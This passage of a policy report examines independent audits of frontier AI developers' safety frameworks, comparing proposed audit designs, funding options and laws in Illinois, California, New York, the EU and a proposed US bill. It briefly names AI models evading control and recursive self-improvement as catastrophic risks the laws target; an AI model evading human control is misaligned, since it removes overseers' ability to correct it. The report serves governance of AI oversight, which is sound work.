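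The reviewer can turn each promise into "controls" that are easy to check. Suppose Aspen's developer has promised to finish its cyber tests before any release. The reviewer compares the date the tests ended with the date customers got the model. If the tests ended on 4 June and the release was on 1 June, the developer broke its promise. An accounting firm could establish that without knowing anything about hacking, which would leave the few specialists free to judge the tests.

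Homewood and colleagues outline three versions:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | Big Four firm and an evaluation group | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Policies and organisation charts | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also operational and technical records |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the report |
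| If the company fails | No delay to its plans | Some delays until it complies in a few key areas | Some delays until it complies in key areas |
| Frequency | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version may help managers, but it would tell outsiders almost nothing, because a company that had broken half its promises could still truthfully announce that a review had taken place. The more ambitious version would give readers a result, and the prospect of delay would give the company a reason to prepare. Research in other fields also suggests that employees work more carefully when they expect an audit and sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior managers.

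### Paying auditors without making them dependent

Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, as a warning about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want audit firms to avoid depending on any one client. Other fields often become concerned when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but a specialist firm that audited five AI developers for equal fees would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditing may need a higher limit.

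The Enron case better supports another of the proposed rules, which would separate auditing from consulting. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's largest accounting firms and got only a small part of its income from Enron, so a 10% limit would not have stopped it from taking the job. But Andersen also sold Enron consulting services, and it risked losing that business too if its audit was harsh.

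Today, AI companies fund some assessments and philanthropists fund others. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but recommend none, because they found little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

- **A levy on the industry** could raise enough money at a low rate. A charge of 0.1% on $20 billion of revenue would bring in $20 million, enough for up to 20 AAL-2 audits at the proposal's lowest estimate of $1 million each.
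- **A pool run by a regulator** could pay auditors directly, so that no developer controlled their fees.
- **Insurers** could require an audit before they cover a developer, and pay for it. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want an honest answer.
- **Business customers** in high-stakes fields could pay for audits of the models they rely on.

A levy or pool would achieve little if each developer still chose its own auditor, because auditors would still compete to please developers. Whoever runs the fund should also assign the auditors. An industry body might choose lenient ones, so a regulator seems the better choice if it can hire people who know which auditors are competent.

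Insurers have little reason to fund investigations into the largest dangers. An insurer that covers losses of up to $500 million pays the same whether a disaster costs $500 million or $500 billion. Brundage and colleagues think insurance works better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Customers' concerns are similarly limited, since a hospital may care a great deal about wrong diagnoses but very little about whether the model speeds up its developer's research.

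### Cost, secrecy, expertise and standards

Fees are a weak objection to auditing the leading companies. The proposal roughly estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper levels. AAL-2 audits of all twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025 would cost at least $12 million, about a sixth of what METR recently raised in commitments. The burden is heavier for small developers, because parts of negotiating terms and protecting secrets take as much time at a small company as at a large one. Homewood and colleagues suggest a simpler review and one staff member to deal with the reviewers, which would reduce the cost but also provide less assurance.

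Companies have more reason to worry about secrecy. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They reply that banks and cloud companies routinely let reviewers in, with precautions such as supervised reading rooms and a record of every file a reviewer opens. Reviewers may also find security holes the company has missed. This is a good answer for most documents and interviews, but it doesn't remove the risk that a reviewer will remember a valuable research idea and use it, perhaps unintentionally, in work for a rival.

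The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the main outside organisations, including government institutes, have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. They propose training academics, and letting specialists without a full qualification do narrow tasks under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole report. Former employees of AI companies would be useful too, but many own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and require other team members to disclose theirs.

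Auditors might also refuse the riskiest jobs for fear that a company would sue them over an honest but damaging report. The proposal would protect them legally if they followed good practice. Together, these measures could probably support AAL-1 audits across the industry fairly soon, but AAL-2 audits take months of work by experienced people, who can't be trained in a few weeks.

Critics can argue that it is too early for standards. Official standards often take years to change, while AI models change within months, and companies may learn to pass a fixed test without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues would therefore keep an audit's goals fixed and let its methods change. This protects against outdated tests but makes audits harder to compare, because two auditors may pursue the same goal with different tasks, budgets and graders.

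Under the proposal, an oversight body would check the auditors, much as the body the United States created after Enron checks the auditors of company accounts. It could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access. If the two auditors often disagreed about the same company, readers would know to give little weight to differences between companies' audit results.

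## Laws and agreements that call for outside auditors

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. It is the first US state to do so, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor will mainly check whether a developer followed the safety framework it wrote. No US law passed by December 2026 requires an outside auditor to decide whether a developer's thresholds are strict enough. The European Commission has the power to examine that question, and a bill in the US Congress would require outside verifiers to answer it for the largest companies.

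### Three things an auditor could check

An auditor could check whether a developer followed its framework, whether its threshold determination was correct, or whether the threshold was adequate. These checks can give different answers. Suppose a developer called Linden promises to give its model ten hacking tasks before release and to add safeguards if the model passes five. Linden runs the tasks on time, counts four passes and releases the model without extra safeguards, so it followed its testing procedure. But its determination was wrong, because its grader wrongly rejected a fifth success. The threshold was also too high, because most specialists think a model that passes even three of the tasks is dangerous.

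A strict auditor might also call the miscount a breach of the framework, since Linden had promised safeguards at five passes. Checking compliance with a numerical threshold therefore partly checks the determination too. If Linden had promised safeguards only when its experts judged the model "dangerous", an auditor could confirm that the experts had met and reached a judgement, but would have no count to check. Most developers have avoided numerical thresholds, so compliance audits will often be limited in this way.

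### Illinois: an annual audit of compliance

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. From 2028 they must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds". The Act doesn't specify how strict the thresholds should be, so a developer could comply by setting one that no model is likely to reach for years.

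The audit clause in the Illinois Act covers only compliance with the section on frameworks, but lawyers have described the audit in different ways. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits more broadly, as "examining model risks and mitigations". Another clause gives some support to this reading, since it lets a federal rule stand in for the Illinois one only if the federal rule requires audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". But the auditor's report has to state only whether the developer substantially complied, where it materially deviated, and how good its internal controls are.

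The audited section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit could cover some determinations. If Linden announced that its model was below the threshold, the auditor might have to check whether that was misleading. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest miscount would probably be exempt. A developer that ran its tests three times and published only the lowest score would find it harder to claim the exemption.

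The Act covers some dangers much better than others. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition doesn't include doubling the pace of AI research. Since the Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, a developer could move its AI research threshold into a separate document and argue that the auditor had no reason to look at it.

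The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", and it doesn't ban auditors from selling consulting services to the same client, although Brundage and colleagues recommended that separation after the Enron case. So it is unclear whether a consultancy that earns money by promoting a developer's tools could also audit that developer.

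Auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make them read the documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The Act doesn't expressly mention interviews with staff or access to the models. Linden's auditor might find a log of the rejected fifth success but would have no clear right to rerun the task or question the person who rejected it.

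Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and the state also receives the redacted copy. The developer can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports the state holds from freedom of information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during a lawsuit.

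The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which equal 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Failing to comply with one's own framework is a violation, so every precise promise carries a small legal risk. A developer can also loosen its framework at any time if it publishes a justification within 30 days. The easiest way to get a clean audit may therefore be to write a vague framework. Public criticism might discourage vagueness, but the Act does little to prevent it.

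The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into that year or later.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire them

Two California laws signed on 9 September 2026 regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to use one. The first, SB 813, requires the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An applicant can charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result.

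The law defines a "covered AI audit" as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. An earlier version of the definition also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators dropped that part, which could have let auditors judge a developer against a standard it hadn't written itself. A developer can still ask a designated organisation for a deeper review, but the law doesn't require it to.

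Each designated organisation has to report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but the law doesn't require it to publish what it found at any company. The law gives developers one incentive to seek an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can consider an audit carried out to one of the standards identified under the law, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

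The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody can sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains. Auditors can't seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. They also can't take the work if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. This restriction is broader than the Illinois rule and more likely to apply to a consultancy that sells a developer's products.

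An earlier version of the bill would have banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version applies the ban only during the audit, so an auditor could give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there right afterwards. The public can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

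The Illinois and California laws could eventually complement each other, because Illinois creates demand for audits and California sets rules for auditors. But Illinois's audit requirement starts on the day California's criteria are due and a year before the register's deadline, so the first auditors in Illinois will probably have to show their competence without the criteria or the register.

### The EU: outside tests, and officials who can intervene

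The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" and to reduce those risks. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. The Act sets no minimum revenue for developers. They can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

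The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to test their own models and to have independent outside evaluators test them too. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and good information security. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time, and can't store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission.

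A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The developer shows this partly with lightweight benchmarks, so poor elicitation could wrongly exempt a model. The second is when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite its best efforts. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Experienced evaluators are scarce, so developers may have good grounds to use this second exception fairly often.

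These evaluators provide evidence about what a model can do, which helps to check the developer's determination. They don't audit whether the developer followed its framework, and the developer still defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable.

The Commission's powers are much broader. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either to investigate a systemic risk or to judge compliance when the developer's information is insufficient. It can request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

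The Commission could therefore examine all three of Linden's failures and act on them, but it is not required to review any particular determination. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 200 times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU code and AI Act |
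|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Auditors and verifiers; no developer has to hire one | Code: signatories. Act: developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Qualifications | Demonstrated competence, with access to frontier safety specialists | Criteria for verifiers due by 2028; registration for auditors | Expertise in the risk and in testing models; good information security |
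| Independence | No financial interest either way; fee can't depend on the result | No relationship likely to impair objectivity; no job-seeking during the audit; verifiers' fees can't depend on the result | Evaluators must be independent; the Commission can appoint its own experts |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | No general right of access to a developer that doesn't hire an auditor | Code: adequate access, information and time. Commission: can request the model and its source code |
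| What is published | Summary and redacted audit report | Criteria and a register of auditors; no duty to publish findings about developers | Summaries of frameworks and model reports where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Loss of designation or registration; referral to the Attorney General | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
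| Start | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Criteria by 1 January 2028; register by 1 January 2029 | Code: July 2025. Commission enforcement: 2 August 2026 |

### New York's disclosure law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely resembles the Illinois law, except that it doesn't require an audit. Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, publish transparency reports, and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of serious incidents. The maximum penalties are the same as in Illinois.

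The New York law doesn't require an outside auditor to check any of the three things that went wrong at Linden. State lawyers could pursue a developer for breaking its framework, but they would first need a reason to suspect that it had, which an Illinois audit could provide. The same companies operate in both states and the redacted reports will be public, so New York may get some of the benefit without an audit rule of its own.

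### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would create two separate checks. The first is an annual compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. It would cover developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The bill would explicitly give the auditor a right of access to personnel and systems as well as documents, so Linden's auditor could question the grader.

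The second check would apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce to assess whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The verifier would cover both the models a developer releases and those it uses internally. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. This would give the developer less opportunity to soften a report before officials saw it than Anthropic and OpenAI have had with some of METR's reviews.

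A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk. It could keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason not to assess their clients too favourably. But it may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make it harder for officials to see which ones matter.

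The bill's maximum penalty for breaking its transparency and audit rules is $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. According to Trahan's office, the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Depending on the final wording, Congress could therefore replace the Illinois audit requirement before anyone has carried out an audit under it.

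*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the bill. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, the danger that AI research thresholds are meant to catch and that the Illinois definition leaves out. As of 1 December the bill remained a proposal, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

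### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

An auditor who examines internal controls would mostly find out whether a company follows its own procedures. As reported, the accord sets no common thresholds or tests, but it includes Meta and xAI, which have had much less outside scrutiny of this kind than Anthropic and OpenAI. The accord could be useful before the Illinois audits begin if both companies hire capable auditors and publish the results, though they face at most embarrassment if they don't.

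### Better verified, but rarely comparable

| Outside body | Did the developer follow its framework? | Was its determination correct? | Was its threshold adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor | Yes | Partly, if the threshold is clear or a public claim is misleading | No |
| California auditor or verifier | Only if hired, and mainly for compliance with state law | Only if the developer asks | Only if the developer asks |
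| New York | No outside audit required | No outside audit required | No outside audit required |
| Evaluator under the EU code | No | Supplies evidence | No |
| European Commission | Can investigate | Can investigate | Can investigate |
| FRONTIER Act auditor (proposed) | Yes | Partly | No |
| FRONTIER Act verifier (proposed) | Yes, as part of governance | Probably, as part of assessing risk controls | Yes |

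None of these arrangements yet gives developers a common threshold for dangerous capabilities. The closest thing is the definition of catastrophic risk, which uses figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions in the California and New York laws, and the federal bill uses the same figures. But these figures describe only the size of a disaster, not how likely it has to be or what test result should concern a developer. One developer could treat a 1% chance of such a disaster as "material" and another could ignore anything below 10%.

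Some of the rules would make comparison easier without making it reliable. In Illinois, large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Each audit report must also explain its methods. A researcher could find out which companies had brought in outside testers more quickly than by searching through system cards. But the disclosures wouldn't help much in comparing results if one company had tested whether its model could help novices and another had tested whether its model could replace an expert.

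California's law requires its agency to align auditing procedures with existing standards to promote "consistency, comparability, and reliability". The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. These groups could agree on common tests, but the law doesn't require them to. Applicants for verifier status propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two designated verifiers may assess similar models quite differently.

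The FRONTIER Act could do more to make developers' decisions comparable. Under the bill, a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, and could use them to impose shared tests, computing budgets or reporting rules. However, the bill's definition of acceptable risk would leave a lot to each verifier's judgement. A developer's protections would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each.

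Anthropic's estimates for novel weapons ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected cost is $50 million at the low end and $20 billion at the high end. A model with $5 billion in expected benefits would easily justify the first cost but fall far short of the second. Two competent verifiers could therefore approve one company's model and reject another's, even if the models were equally dangerous.

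The European Commission can obtain non-public information from several developers. It could confidentially compare the evidence behind their determinations and tell one developer that its threshold is much laxer than the others'. This could push developers towards similar standards even if the public never saw the comparison. The Illinois audit rules give state officials no equivalent right, since the state isn't entitled to the full reports.

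### The case for mandatory audits

The main argument for compulsory audits is that companies with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer for them, and companies that do volunteer can later withdraw or rewrite their policies. A legal duty would apply whether or not a company was willing to be audited.

An audit requirement would also protect careful developers from some competitive pressure. If only one company spends months answering an auditor's questions, its rivals can use that time to get ahead, but requiring audits of all large companies would spread the burden more evenly. A $1 million audit would cost even the smallest company that Illinois covers only 0.2% of its annual revenue.

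A predictable audit requirement could also ease the shortage of auditors. Firms have little reason to train auditors while the work depends on a few developers' goodwill. They would have more reason if every large developer needed an audit in 2028. The requirement seems to have political support. Saxena reports that Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo named third-party auditing among the measures that both large developers and safety advocates support.

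### The case for voluntary audits

Supporters of voluntary audits can reply that the most informative outside checks so far have been voluntary, such as METR's investigation of Anthropic's pace of research. An Illinois auditor could meet the law's requirements with a much shallower review of whether the company followed its framework. Developers might then point to the required audit and stop inviting outsiders to examine harder questions.

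Because there are few experts and no settled auditing standards, a rushed mandate could also send the work to firms that can check paperwork but can't judge the quality of a biology test. Under California's approach, the state would first work out what makes an auditor competent, and legislators could require audits later. Virginia is also being cautious and has told officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers would work, according to DLA Piper.

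The cost to small companies is a weaker objection to these laws. The Illinois law covers only companies with large revenues, and coverage under the federal bill also depends on AI spending. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, argued in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that this would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

The shortage of experts justifies limiting what a mandate covers, but it doesn't justify having no mandate. Legislators could start by requiring the procedural checks that accountants can already do, and leave specialists to examine determinations that are close to a threshold. The law would still need to stop companies from passing an audit by promising very little, which Illinois hasn't done. Requiring every threshold to specify a few things, such as the tasks, the computing budget and the score that triggers action, would give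 auditors something definite to check, even if each developer still chose its own numbers.
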